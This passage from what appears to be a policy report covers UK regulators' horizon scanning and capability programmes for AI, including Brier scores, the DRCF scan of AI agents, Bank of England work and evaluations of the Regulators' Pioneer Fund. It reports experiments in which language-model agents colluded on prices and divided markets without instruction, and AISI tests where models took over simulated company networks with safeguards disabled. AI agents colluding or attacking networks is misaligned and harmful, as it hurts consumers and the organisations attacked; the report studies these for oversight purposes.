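| Forecasting | Anyone can check the answer later | It needs a precise question | Judging likelihood and looking back |
| Automated scanning | Software reads far more than staff can | It favours whatever people write about most | Gathering and first filtering |

Forecasting makes it easiest to learn from mistakes. Forecasters give a probability for a question with a definite answer, such as whether agents will submit 5% of the applications at any large British bank by the end of 2028. Afterwards, someone calculates each forecaster's Brier score:

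Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Averaging scores over many questions shows whose judgement to trust. But many early signals are too vague to turn into forecasting questions until somebody works out what they mean.

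Scenario writers describe several different futures and check whether a plan would work in each, without trying to predict which one will happen. If the FCA's guidance on lending would fail in any future where most borrowers use AI agents, the FCA has a reason to improve it even if nobody can say how likely such a future is.

Automated scanning appeals to regulators with few staff because a language model can sort thousands of papers, job advertisements and incident reports. However, it is difficult to test fairly using past events. Giving a model documents from 2021 won't show whether it would have spotted the rise of chatbots if it was trained on later text that describes it. A fair test is to record the risks the model flags now and check in two or three years whether they emerged. Staff also have to watch for repetition, since 100 articles about one press release are only one signal.

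### The DRCF's scan of AI agents

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a good public example of a scan by several regulators. The forum has a horizon scanning team, which combined desk research, the call for views and workshops with specialists from the four members. The team also borrowed four scenarios from earlier work by the ICO. They depend on how capable AI agents become and how many people adopt them:

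| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Scarce simple agents | Just good enough to be everywhere |
| **High capability** | Agents in waiting | Ubiquitous agents |

Specialists from each regulator searched these scenarios for "synergy", where their powers overlap and cooperating could save effort, and "friction", where their requirements seem to conflict. The scenario in which mediocre agents are widespread is arguably the most useful, because people tend to assume that more capable agents are more dangerous. Millions of people relying on an agent that misreads one contract in 50 could lose more than a few people using a highly capable one.

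The exercise was good at finding overlaps between regulators' responsibilities. A single AI shopping assistant could raise questions of data protection for the ICO, network security for the ICO and Ofcom, financial rules for the FCA, online safety for Ofcom, and competition and consumer law for the CMA. Agents may also combine data from several sources, making it unclear which organisation is responsible for it under data protection law.

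The scan also found some tension between AI agents and data protection law. An agent often works better with access to all of a user's data, but the law lets a company use only the personal data it needs for the task. The law also calls for human involvement when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Companies said that monitoring every step taken by a group of agents is impractical, and suggested overseeing the results instead. Asking users for approval more often wouldn't necessarily help, because they tire of the requests and start agreeing automatically.

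The DRCF describes experiments in which agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. In some experiments, they divided markets between them. The DRCF notes that all these results come from controlled or simulated conditions. This is a sensible way to report an early signal because it lets the CMA start thinking about how to detect collusion between agents without assuming that shops already face it.

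The paper is weaker on likelihood and on who should act. It refers to the "medium-term future" without specifying a date and assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. The next steps are mainly projects that each regulator was already running or planning. A company reading them would learn what concerns the regulators, but not which concern takes priority or what would make them change a rule. The DRCF says the paper isn't policy, which partly explains the caution, but regulators can say what would trigger a review without deciding its outcome in advance.

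During 2026/27, the DRCF plans to scan three subjects: the future of the interfaces between people, companies and digital services; consumer robots and other physical AI; and how new technologies may together change everyday life. The DRCF says a new Research Lab will coordinate its members' research plans. This could prevent the four regulators from commissioning similar studies, for example on robots.

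The forum is also asking about consumers. A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF call for input on consumer interest and AI* (2026) reports that the first phase, which closed on 3 July, asked which risks from AI people feel exposed to and which they would accept in return for its benefits. This is a useful correction to scans that rely mostly on input from companies. It will still miss harms people can't see, such as an agent steering them towards a more expensive loan, so the DRCF would need to combine the answers with tests of real products.

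Companies at the DRCF's roundtables worried about speed, and Wiggin lists "Speed is outpacing assurance" among the lessons the forum drew from them. Wiggin also lists a suggestion that developers release new capabilities in stages so that people can monitor them in real time. Staged release would also let horizon scanners see how 1,000 people use an agent before it reaches 10 million.

### The Bank of England and "wait and see"

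The House of Commons Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this and described the Bank's efforts to find risks early.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, watches four areas: AI in the main decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In April 2026, it judged that financial firms weren't yet using generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the system. It also expected the risk to grow, possibly fast, and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and markets.

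These judgements draw on several sources. The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years and hear from the AI Consortium. The Bank held three roundtables in late 2025, with British-focused banks, the largest global banks, and insurers. It also talks to market participants outside its regulatory remit, which matters because a fund it doesn't supervise can still start a wave of selling.

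The Treasury Committee also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for AI. In a stress test, firms or regulators work out how a severe shock would affect a firm's finances or the financial system. The Bank agreed that such tests are valuable but didn't promise a separate one for AI. Breeden says the Bank is instead analysing a range of scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption, and will use them to broaden the outcomes its wider stress tests cover. It is also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests.

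Horizon scanning has to cover dangers such as a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices, which could hurt lenders as more AI investment comes to depend on debt. This could happen even if every bank used AI perfectly, so a scan limited to faults in AI systems would miss it.

The Bank is also working with authorities abroad on simulations of herding, where AI trading agents all do the same thing at once. Researchers could let agents trade in an artificial market and then make prices fall suddenly. If ten funds use the same model, all ten may sell, which pushes prices down further and prompts more selling. The researchers could repeat the test with different models to see how much of the fall came from similarity between the agents. The Bank may also explore whether changing an agent's objectives would make it less likely to worsen a crash.

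Such a change would be hard to introduce because no fund has much reason to go first. A fund whose agent holds back during a crash may lose money while its competitors sell. If the simulations show a serious problem, a voluntary code probably won't solve it, and regulators would have to require every fund to make the change.

The Bank is plainly doing a lot of scanning, which is a good answer to the charge that it is merely waiting. But the committee also complained about what happens after the scan. It wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud suppliers as critical to the financial system by the end of 2026, which would bring them under direct oversight. Breeden confirmed in April that the Treasury had designated none, more than a year after it gained the power, and was still gathering evidence. Regulators and suppliers have known for years that the financial system depends on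 these suppliers. More scanning will add little unless someone decides how much evidence is needed to designate them.

### A shared international evidence base

Regulators can draw on the International AI Safety Report 2026 for some of their evidence on AI risks. Published in February, it reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily use the same evidence.

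The report saves a regulator with two AI specialists months of reading. It also gives the FCA and the ICO a common starting point, so they can spend a workshop discussing AI agents that handle loans instead of arguing over what agents can do. But because the report covers general-purpose AI across the whole economy, regulators still have to look for developments in their own sectors. A rail regulator, for example, would have to find out for itself which signalling products are about to use a language model.

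After publishing their first full report in January 2025, the report's organisers issued two shorter updates in October and November because AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication.

### How accurate old scans were

To judge a scan, a researcher has to check several years later what happened to the developments it flagged and the ones it rejected. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) collects methods used to forecast health technologies three to 20 years ahead, partly so that others could check them afterwards and learn which to trust.

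The most informative check comes from Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the health service about new technologies. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) treats its predictions like the results of a medical test. Three to five years after each prediction, experts judged whether the technology had made a significant impact. The researchers then calculated:

- **Sensitivity, or hit rate:** the centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter.
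- **Specificity:** it had correctly passed over 73% of those that didn't.
- **Positive predictive value:** only 14% of its flags were right.
- **Negative predictive value:** 98% of the technologies it passed over indeed had little impact.

About six out of seven flags were false alarms. The hit rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. This range is consistent with the centre having caught five out of only seven important technologies, in which case one more miss would have changed the result a lot.

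The centre in the study issued warnings to help the health service control how technologies spread, so a successful warning might have reduced the impact that the experts later measured. This problem would be worse for AI risks. If regulators warn banks about loan agents and the banks block fraudulent applications in time, the warning will look like a false alarm. Scanners should therefore record how people responded to each warning, and count risks that someone prevented separately from those that never appeared.

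Conservation scientists had a better record, though by a looser standard. *Ten Years On* follows up the 15 issues they identified in 2009. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three hadn't emerged. A third of the choices were right if only widespread effects count, and 73% were right if moderate effects count too. The scientists were reviewing their own scan, which may have made them generous, and they assessed only the 15 issues they had chosen, so the results don't show how many important ones they missed. They still choose 15 issues a year, and the latest list includes new AI tools, according to BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*.

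Spain's public network for assessing health technology has also checked its scans, by counting how many of the technologies it identified later received a full assessment. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from its main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, and the network had identified all of them three years earlier, which is a useful warning. But an assessment shows that officials took an interest in a technology, not that it changed patients' treatment, and the scan itself may have prompted that interest.

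The Spanish and conservation figures don't show what the scanners missed. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, looked for misses by comparing the British centre's work on drugs with databases kept by the people who used its warnings and by partners abroad. British regulators could do the same for AI by comparing their scans with Singapore's or the EU's and looking into every risk that appears on only one list.

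These percentages do not apply directly to AI, because the studies used different definitions of success and a drug is easier to track than a new kind of fraud. But regulators should expect most of the risks they flag not to materialise, and budget accordingly.

### When false alarms are worth the cost

Suppose that 5 out of 100 signals will turn out to matter. A scan flags 20 and catches 4 of the 5:

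| | Will matter | Won't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The scanners catch 4 of the 5 real risks, a hit rate of 80%, but only 4 of their 20 flags (20%) are right. A minister who sees the 16 false alarms might conclude that the scanners are incompetent.

The scan would look even worse if it were judged by its number of correct calls. It got 83 signals right (4 + 79), while a team that flagged nothing would have got 95 right and missed every risk. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, says of airport fog that forecasters may be justified in warning too often when missing an event has serious consequences. Scores based on squared errors, such as the Brier score, penalise such over-warning heavily. Regulators can use these scores to compare forecasters' probabilities, but they should judge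 a list of flags by the risks it catches and the resources it uses.

The cost of a scan depends on how each flag is followed up. Suppose it costs £100,000 to gather and filter the 100 signals, and £20,000 for a specialist to investigate each of the 20 flags. The total is £100,000 + (20 × £20,000) = £500,000. The scan catches four risks, so it saves more than it costs if early action prevents more than £125,000 of harm per risk on average. If early action prevents only half of the harm, the risks would have to threaten more than £250,000 of harm each on average.

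The regulators could also investigate the other 80 signals, which would cost another 80 × £20,000 = £1.6 million and catch the one remaining risk. That is too much to spend on catching a fault that might cost borrowers £300,000, but well worth it for one that might bring down a bank, so the scan in the example flags too few signals of the more serious kind. The sensible answer is to set a lower threshold for investigating possible catastrophes than for ordinary losses, or to give the rejected signals a quick second look at perhaps £1,000 each.

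False alarms do far more harm if regulators respond to a flag with a ban. If they had blocked 16 harmless products, customers would have gone without them, and companies would have stopped telling horizon scanners about their plans. A flag should therefore lead first to an investigation, and to new rules only if the investigation confirms a risk.

Flags are also less likely to be right when the signals that matter are rarer. If only one signal in 100 mattered and the scan was otherwise just as good, about one flag in 22 would be right instead of one in five. People who scan for extreme AI risks should expect similarly few of their flags to be right, and they should explain this to ministers before the first false alarm.

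### What the cyber tests mean for annual scans

AISI measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and its results have repeatedly gone out of date within months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains one of AISI's measures, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over.

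| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of tasks doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | It cuts the estimate to 4.7 months |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network |
| By May 2026 | A newer version of the same model completes it in 6 of 10 attempts, and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 |
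| December 2026 | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have beaten Zero Energy, its hardest range |

Zero Energy was a much harder test than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Astra failed a single completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs. AISI, which built the range, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

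The result doesn't prove that the models could break into any well-run company. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The doubling times are also uncertain, since AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. But these weaknesses don't explain why the spring models failed and the autumn models succeeded every time.

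A scan finished in November 2025 would have used the eight-month doubling estimate, which implies that the length of tasks grows 2.8-fold in a year (2 to the power of 12/8). The February estimate implies 5.9-fold growth, and Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded even that trend. The International AI Safety Report 2026 came out before any model had beaten The Last Ones. Anyone who relied on the scan or the report until its next edition would have missed most of the year's change.

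Consultation also takes time. The DRCF stopped taking views on agents on 6 November 2025 and published its paper 145 days later, on 31 March 2026. That is about one doubling at AISI's February estimate. The DRCF wrote that most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps. By the summer, agents left to work for hours or days had caused the incidents Narayan described to Parliament.

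Annual scans still make sense for things that change slowly, such as consumers' attitudes, the spread of household robots or banks' dependence on a few suppliers. The Bank and the FCA can probably track adoption with a survey every two years if they hold roundtables in between, because banks take longer to install AI systems than developers take to improve them. Two years would be far too long between surveys of cyber capability, which would grow about 34-fold in that time if it doubled every 4.7 months.

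For fast-moving risks, regulators need to check results as they arrive and agree beforehand which ones require action. They might decide that banks must bring forward their security tests once any model breaches a hardened network. The trigger shouldn't depend on a product launch, because AISI found a marked improvement between two versions of the same model. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A sector regulator with a trigger in place could have turned that advice into specific instructions the same week.

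The tests also need replacing before they stop being informative. By May, the best models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's main set, so the set could no longer measure further improvement. AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre, and models beat the hardest of them by December. A regulator that relies on these results should ask how much of the current test models still fail, and treat the limits of any model that passes everything as unknown.

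## What evaluations of capacity programmes for regulators have found

Regulators can map risks, run a sandbox and agree triggers for new AI capabilities without getting any better at preventing harm. Evaluators who want to know whether such work pays off therefore have to distinguish a programme's outputs from its outcomes. An output is what a programme produces, such as a report, and an outcome is what changes because of it, such as fewer wrongly refused loans. They can look for evidence at five levels:

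| Level | Example from lending | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Supervisors attend a course on testing models | Attendance records |
| Output | They write a guide to testing for bias | Read the guide |
| Learning | They notice faults they would have missed before | Test them before and after the course |
| Changed practice | They test banks' models and make banks fix the faults | Inspection files |
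| Fewer harms | Banks wrongly refuse fewer applicants | Compare refusals with those at similar banks outside the programme |

The evidence that matters most, at the bottom of the table, is harder to collect than the evidence at the top. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute launched in 2022 with Britain's national standards and measurement bodies, offers a searchable database of AI standards, along with training and events. Counting the standards in the database is easy, but it is much harder to find out whether a rail inspector ever used one to question a supplier.

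### The Regulators' Pioneer Fund

The third round of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund is Britain's most thoroughly evaluated programme of this kind. It gave up to £12 million to 24 projects run by regulators and local authorities, an average of about £500,000 each. Nine projects lasted eight months, and the other 15 lasted 12 to 18 months. The fund aims to help businesses bring new products to market faster, and this round also favoured projects that served net zero, the cost of living or local innovation.

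The government hired the National Centre for Social Research, an independent research organisation, to evaluate round 3 of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund over three years. DSIT published the *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 final evaluation report* in May 2026. The full study, *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Round 3)* (Kotecha, Link and Stevens, 2025), draws on 99 interviews and observations. These included 70 interviews with project leads, including ten from earlier rounds, and 17 with businesses and others who had benefited. Only six were with organisations that had applied unsuccessfully or never applied.

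### How contribution analysis works

The evaluators couldn't compare the 24 projects with 24 similar ones that got no money, so they used contribution analysis. In this method, evaluators write down how a programme is supposed to cause a change, then check whether the evidence fits that account better than other explanations. Kotecha and colleagues describe the process in a technical report, and it comes down to six steps:

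1. Draw up a theory of change, a diagram of how money and staff time should lead to activities, outputs and outcomes.
2. Turn the diagram into claims. Each one names an outcome, what the programme contributed and the steps in between.
3. Collect evidence for and against each claim, and ask about other possible causes.
4. Revise the claims as evidence comes in.
5. Score the final claims on fixed scales.
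6. Combine the scores into a judgement of the whole programme.

One claim was that the fund makes regulators see innovation as part of their job. A grant was supposed to let a team try something risky and show that it works, which would make senior managers confident enough to continue. One project leader's account fits this well. The leader said colleagues could discuss the team's tool in theory for ever, but showing it to senior managers was "a real wow moment".

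DSIT's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (RPF3) Evaluation Short-term project case studies* (2024) distinguishes "necessary" evidence, a step that must have happened if a claim is true, from "sufficient" evidence, which is close to conclusive. Suppose a regulator says a sandbox changed how it inspects AI. Its inspectors must at least have heard about the results, but an email telling them all would prove very little. Inspection files showing that they had started asking new questions taken from the sandbox would be much harder to explain any other way.

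Contribution analysis has a weakness at the fourth step, because a claim that evaluators have adjusted to fit the interviews tends to score well when they check it against the same interviews. The evaluators rewrote the claims several times and discussed them in workshops with the staff who ran the fund. But rewriting also made the results more informative. An early claim covered both regulators working with one another and regulators influencing others abroad. After the evaluators split it in two, they found strong evidence for cooperation and weak evidence for influence.

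### What the grades mean

The evaluators rated each claim from very weak to very strong on plausibility (whether the account makes sense), completeness (whether it explains everything they observed and leaves no rival explanation) and strength of evidence (how well the sources support it).

| Claim about the fund | Plausibility | Completeness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators become more willing to support innovation | Very strong | Strong | Strong |
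| They become more capable of supporting it | Very strong | Strong | Strong |
| They work together more | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| They influence other regulators | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| They engage more with industry | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| The regulatory environment improves | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

The best evidence of greater willingness is that some regulators planned to keep paying for what they had started. About half of the 24 projects had found further money. Six said they would fund themselves, five had money from elsewhere, mainly government departments, and one planned to charge its users. A regulator that spends its own scarce money on a new tool probably values it, but only six projects had this kind of commitment, and a grant from a ministry mostly shows that the ministry valued the project.

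The change was also mostly confined to the project teams. Some businesses told the evaluators they noticed no difference when dealing with other parts of the same regulator, such as the staff who check compliance. Kotecha and colleagues didn't interview the regulators' senior leaders, although the first claim depends on those leaders' attitudes. The evidence on capability was strongest in six cases where regulators had put their new approach fully into use.

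Some regulators with projects in earlier rounds had since set up innovation hubs or made innovation a formal aim, which gives some reason to expect wider change later. However, the evaluators spoke to people from only ten of the 35 earlier projects. Taking part was voluntary, and the evaluators acknowledge that people from successful projects may have been more willing to talk.

The evaluators graded two claims about the fund's effects "weak" mainly because they had found little evidence either way. It was too early to see whether the regulatory environment had improved, and they had no interviews with foreign regulators who could say whether British work had influenced them. On the technical report's scale, however, "weak" means that the evidence generally contradicts a claim, and "moderate" means that it is mixed or inconclusive. The two grades could therefore be misread as evidence against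 effects that are possible but unproven.

### The fund's AI projects

Two of the 24 projects dealt directly with AI. The Office for Nuclear Regulation worked with the Environment Agency on a pilot sandbox for two possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry, the first sandbox that British nuclear regulators had run. Companies could get advice in the sandbox without affecting later decisions about their products. The MHRA worked on AI whose reasoning people can't follow, which European Pharmaceutical Review's *MHRA granted almost £1m to advance digital and data regulation* calls "black-box" AI. It wanted a method for judging whether doctors can understand what an algorithm's decision means for their patient, which is different from understanding how the algorithm reached it.

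A related ICO-led project tested a joint advice service for digital companies the year before the DRCF opened its AI and Digital Hub. Regulators developed the experiment further after the grant ended.

The evaluators graded the fund as a whole, so their results don't show whether its AI projects did better or worse than the others. The leader of one short project, which the evaluators don't name, said that without the grant the regulator would probably have waited for others to try sandboxes, and that it was already thinking about running more. This is encouraging evidence that the regulator changed its practice, but it doesn't show that the regulator can now recognise an unsafe AI system.

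A drone project in western Scotland may be more useful to AI regulators than either AI project, because it shows how a regulator's lack of specialists can delay other organisations' work. DSIT's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (RPF3) Evaluation Long-term project case studies* (2025) describes how Argyll and Bute Council planned to fly drones in the same airspace as crewed aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority was still building its own drone expertise, so it could give only limited guidance and couldn't process the request in time. Although the council had a grant and an expert contractor, it had to test its deliveries of school meals, post and hospital supplies in corridors closed to other aircraft.

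Other councils had similar problems with their autonomous vehicles, and the evaluators treated this as evidence that partly contradicted the claim about regulators working together. They accepted that the sector regulators had a duty to enforce their rules. A regulator that stops a trial because it doesn't meet the rules may be showing the capability needed to keep the public safe.

### A randomised trial of digital training

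The best-designed of these evaluations studied a course for civil servants in general, not for regulators. Government Skills, a unit of the Cabinet Office, hired the consultancy ICF to run a small pilot trial of its Digital Excellence Programme, an online course mainly for senior civil servants. It wanted to know whether the course worked and whether a randomised trial was practical in the civil service. *LMEP-funded Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Evaluation*, the trial plan by Barnard, Zaidi and colleagues, limited the trial to people who weren't already digital or data specialists.

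In ICF's *Pilot Randomised Control Trial of the Digital Excellence Programme*, 158 people first answered a survey about their attitudes, behaviour and intentions. ICF then randomly assigned each person either to take three modules of three to five hours each, on data, digital services and AI, or to wait until after the trial. Random assignment matters because people who choose a course are often keener than their colleagues and would probably have improved more even without it.

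At the end, 115 people answered the survey again, 47 who had been offered the course and 68 who had waited:

| | Offered the course | Waited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data culture | 50.9 | 48.5 | 2.4 |
| Digital culture | 51.1 | 48.3 | 2.8 |
| AI confidence | 51.6 | 48.2 | 3.4 |
| **Overall score** | **153.9** | **144.8** | **9.1** |

The overall difference was statistically significant but fairly modest, at about 6%. ICF found no significant difference in how productive people said they were, but the trial was small enough to have missed a real effect, and ICF had no established way to measure productivity.

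The "AI confidence" score is also a poor guide to competence. Someone can finish a short course much more confident about AI and still be unable to spot a flawed test of a lending model. ICF wrote the survey itself, and nobody had checked it against how people behave at work. The AI module dated from 2023, and participants asked for an update.

Dropout may also have affected the result. If the random draw split the 158 people evenly, 32 of the 79 offered the course were missing from the final survey, compared with 11 of the 79 who waited. Those who didn't finish probably got less out of the course. If the missing 32 had scored the same as the people who waited, the difference would shrink from 9.1 points to about 5.4.

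Participants' answers suggest why training may not change practice. While 74% said the course gave them new information, only 45% said they could practise at work what they had learned, and 32% said they could discuss it with other learners. A regulator that wants its staff to test AI systems should probably give them a real system to test with colleagues soon after the course.

Government Skills' *Evaluation of the Digital Excellence Programme for senior leaders* (2025) describes the results as not definitive, which is fair. The trial was still worth running because it showed that a fair comparison is possible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Achieving your Potential Training Pilot*, by Schuster, Steenmans and Woodhouse, covers another randomised trial in the civil service, of a course for future managers. In Brazil, the Blavatnik School of Government and its partners plan a much larger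 trial, in which they will randomly assign 1,000 public managers and policy staff to a digital leadership course or a waiting list. They will also hold an innovation competition to judge what people produce as well as what they say about themselves.

### Weaknesses the evaluations share

| Programme | Main evidence | Comparison group | Highest level with reasonable support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' Pioneer Fund, round 3 | Interviews, mostly with project leaders | None | Changed practice, in some projects |
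| DRCF's AI and Digital Hub | Interviews, documents and feedback | None | Learning, as participants described it |
| AI Airlock pilot | Observation, documents and interviews | None | Learning about gaps in the rules |
| Digital Excellence Programme | Surveys before and after | Randomly assigned | Learning, as participants described it |

None of these evaluations shows that a programme reduced harm, and most of the evidence comes from people who had reason to favour it. Project leaders who hope for another grant are unlikely to tell the funder's evaluators that the last one was wasted. Their answers may still be true, and they did complain about paperwork, short deadlines and poor contractors. But people are also bad at judging their own skills, even when they are trying to be honest.

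A programme's effect is hard to separate from other influences without a comparison group. The Pioneer Fund's short projects began in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and almost any regulator would have taken more interest in AI that year even without a grant. The evaluators looked for other explanations mainly by asking interviewees, and project leaders gave the fund all the credit.

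A badly chosen comparison group can also mislead. *The Civil Service Directors Leadership Programme Evaluation Update*, from the UK government, describes a comparison between people admitted to a leadership course and unsuccessful applicants. If the selectors chose well, the people they admitted were already stronger. The first groups were also too small for a conclusive result.

The evaluators held their final interviews with most Pioneer Fund projects around the time funding ended, when teams still had their staff and enthusiasm. Some projects depended on people with short contracts, so a regulator might appear capable at the final interview and lose its only specialist soon afterwards.

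The aims of these programmes are also a problem for anyone interested in safety. None of the Pioneer Fund's six claims is that regulators find more risks or stop more dangerous products. Consumer safety appears mainly as a reason for people to adopt new products. A team that learned to recognise and reject unsafe AI systems would barely improve its score for supporting innovation. An evaluator could rate the fund highly even if regulators had become quicker to approve both good and bad products.

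### A stronger design

A better evaluation would start by testing what staff can do before the programme begins. Suppose 18 regulators are joining a programme on finding gaps in the rules for AI. Evaluators could give a team at each one a file on an invented product, such as an AI agent that arranges loans. They would plant ten faults in it, such as a supplier who can change the model without notice, or a risk that falls outside every regulator's remit. They would also include ten features that look suspicious but are harmless, so that a team could not get full marks by objecting to everything.

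Teams should use whatever tools they have at work, including AI. The markers shouldn't know which teams have been through the programme, and each test needs a new file of similar difficulty so that nobody can answer from memory.

The same method could test software as well as training. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that the MHRA has £1 million from the Pioneer Fund to test how AI can support its experts in scientific advice, clinical trial assessment and licensing. The MHRA could give experts files with planted errors, let half of them use the AI, and compare how many errors each half finds. This would also show whether experts who use the AI become less careful about errors it misses.

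To get a comparison group without excluding anyone, the organisers could stagger the start. They would draw lots to put the 18 regulators into three groups of six, and test all of them every six months:

| Group | January–June 2027 | July–December 2027 | January–June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the programme | In the programme | In the programme |
| B | Waiting | In the programme | In the programme |
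| C | Waiting | Waiting | In the programme |

Suppose that in June 2027 group A's teams find 70% of the planted faults, up from 40% at the start. Groups B and C have gone from 40% to 50%, because everyone has read more about AI and got used to the test. The programme's effect is then (70 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 20 percentage points, not the 30 that an evaluator would report from group A alone.

Regulators that work closely together should start at the same time. If the ICO joined in January and the FCA in July, the ICO would share what it had learned with the FCA through the DRCF in the meantime. That would help the FCA but make the programme look less effective than it was. Large and small regulators should also be spread across the groups, since a random draw could otherwise put most of the well-staffed ones in one group.

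Test scores show learning, but evaluators would still need to find out whether that learning changes anything. They could keep a public log of every gap that regulators find, recording the date, which body can fix it, how that body responded and what changed. The MHRA's plan to tie the next AI Airlock findings to specific actions is a start. An independent reviewer should then judge whether each change dealt with the risk and whether it would have happened anyway. A good reason for rejecting a finding should count as a response, since regulators shouldn't change their rules after every suggestion.

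### What small numbers hide

Even this design would miss modest effects, because there are so few regulators. Suppose scores typically vary by 15 points from one regulator to another (the standard deviation). When evaluators compare the six regulators in group A with the 12 that are waiting, the uncertainty in the difference is:

standard error = 15 × √(1/6 + 1/12) = 7.5 points

With an error that large, they would have at least a one-in-four chance of missing a true gain of 20 points, by the usual standard of statistical significance. If baseline scores predict later scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for them reduces the standard error to about 5.4 points and the chance of missing the gain to about one in 20. Even then, a 10-point gain would more likely than not be missed. Testing more people at each regulator would help only a little, because colleagues share the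 same managers, guidance and training. Including regulators from other countries would help more.

Serious harms are even harder to study. Suppose AI causes four serious incidents a year across all these sectors, and the programme cuts the underlying rate to two. If evaluators counted two incidents in the following year, they couldn't conclude much, since there is a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer even if the rate is still four. To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, they would need records from about 12 years before the programme and 12 years after it. By then, the AI systems and the companies using them would have changed so much that evaluators could learn little from the comparison.

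Incident counts can also rise while harm falls. Suppose banks using AI make 100 seriously wrong lending decisions a year, and regulators find ten of them. After the regulators are trained, banks make only 60 because they know that supervisors will check, but regulators now find 18 of them, or 30%. Harm has fallen by 40%, but known cases have risen by 80%. A minister who saw only the known cases might cancel the programme.

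Evaluators can partly solve this by checking a random sample of loan decisions themselves, at banks whose regulators have joined the programme and at banks whose regulators are still waiting to join. This works for common harms such as wrongful refusals. For rare disasters, evaluators have to rely on planted faults and near misses, and examine each serious incident to see whether a regulator had the warning signs on file and how it responded.

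## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

The AI programmes are too new, and involve too few regulators, for anyone to count the harm they have prevented. American airlines and nuclear operators have pooled what they know about risks for decades, and both industries have accident data covering many years. Cybersecurity has less measurable data, but it provides evidence on whether legal protection persuades companies to share information.

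### How US airlines and their regulator choose fixes

From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Bozin writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that airlines, pilots and manufacturers had already started on a joint safety plan without the government. In 1998, they and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, combined their work in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

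Industry and government each supply one of CAST's two chairs, and members send officials senior enough to commit their organisations to act. The team deals with one type of accident at a time:

1. Analysts reconstruct past accidents. In their first study, of crews who flew working aircraft into the ground, they took ten well-documented crashes and listed what went wrong at each point.
2. They propose fixes and score how effective each would be.
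3. A second team asks whether each fix is technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and whether it would need a long rule-making process.
4. That team combines the best fixes into a few projects, with a plan stating who must do what, by when and at what cost.
5. A permanent measurement team estimates how much each project would reduce the risk of every accident on record, then tracks how far airlines have put it into practice.

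The first two studies produced 298 possible fixes, which CAST reduced to 13 projects.

To rank hazards, CAST uses fatality risk, which counts the share of people on board who died. RASG-PA's *Guidance Material for Implementing a Collaborative Safety Team (CST)* (2023), written for aviation authorities in the Americas, gives the formula:

fatality risk = sum of the shares killed in each accident / millions of flights

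If three accidents in a year kill everyone on one aircraft, 20 of 100 people on another and 25 of 50 on a third, they count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 full losses. Over 3 million flights, that gives a fatality risk of 0.57 per million flights.

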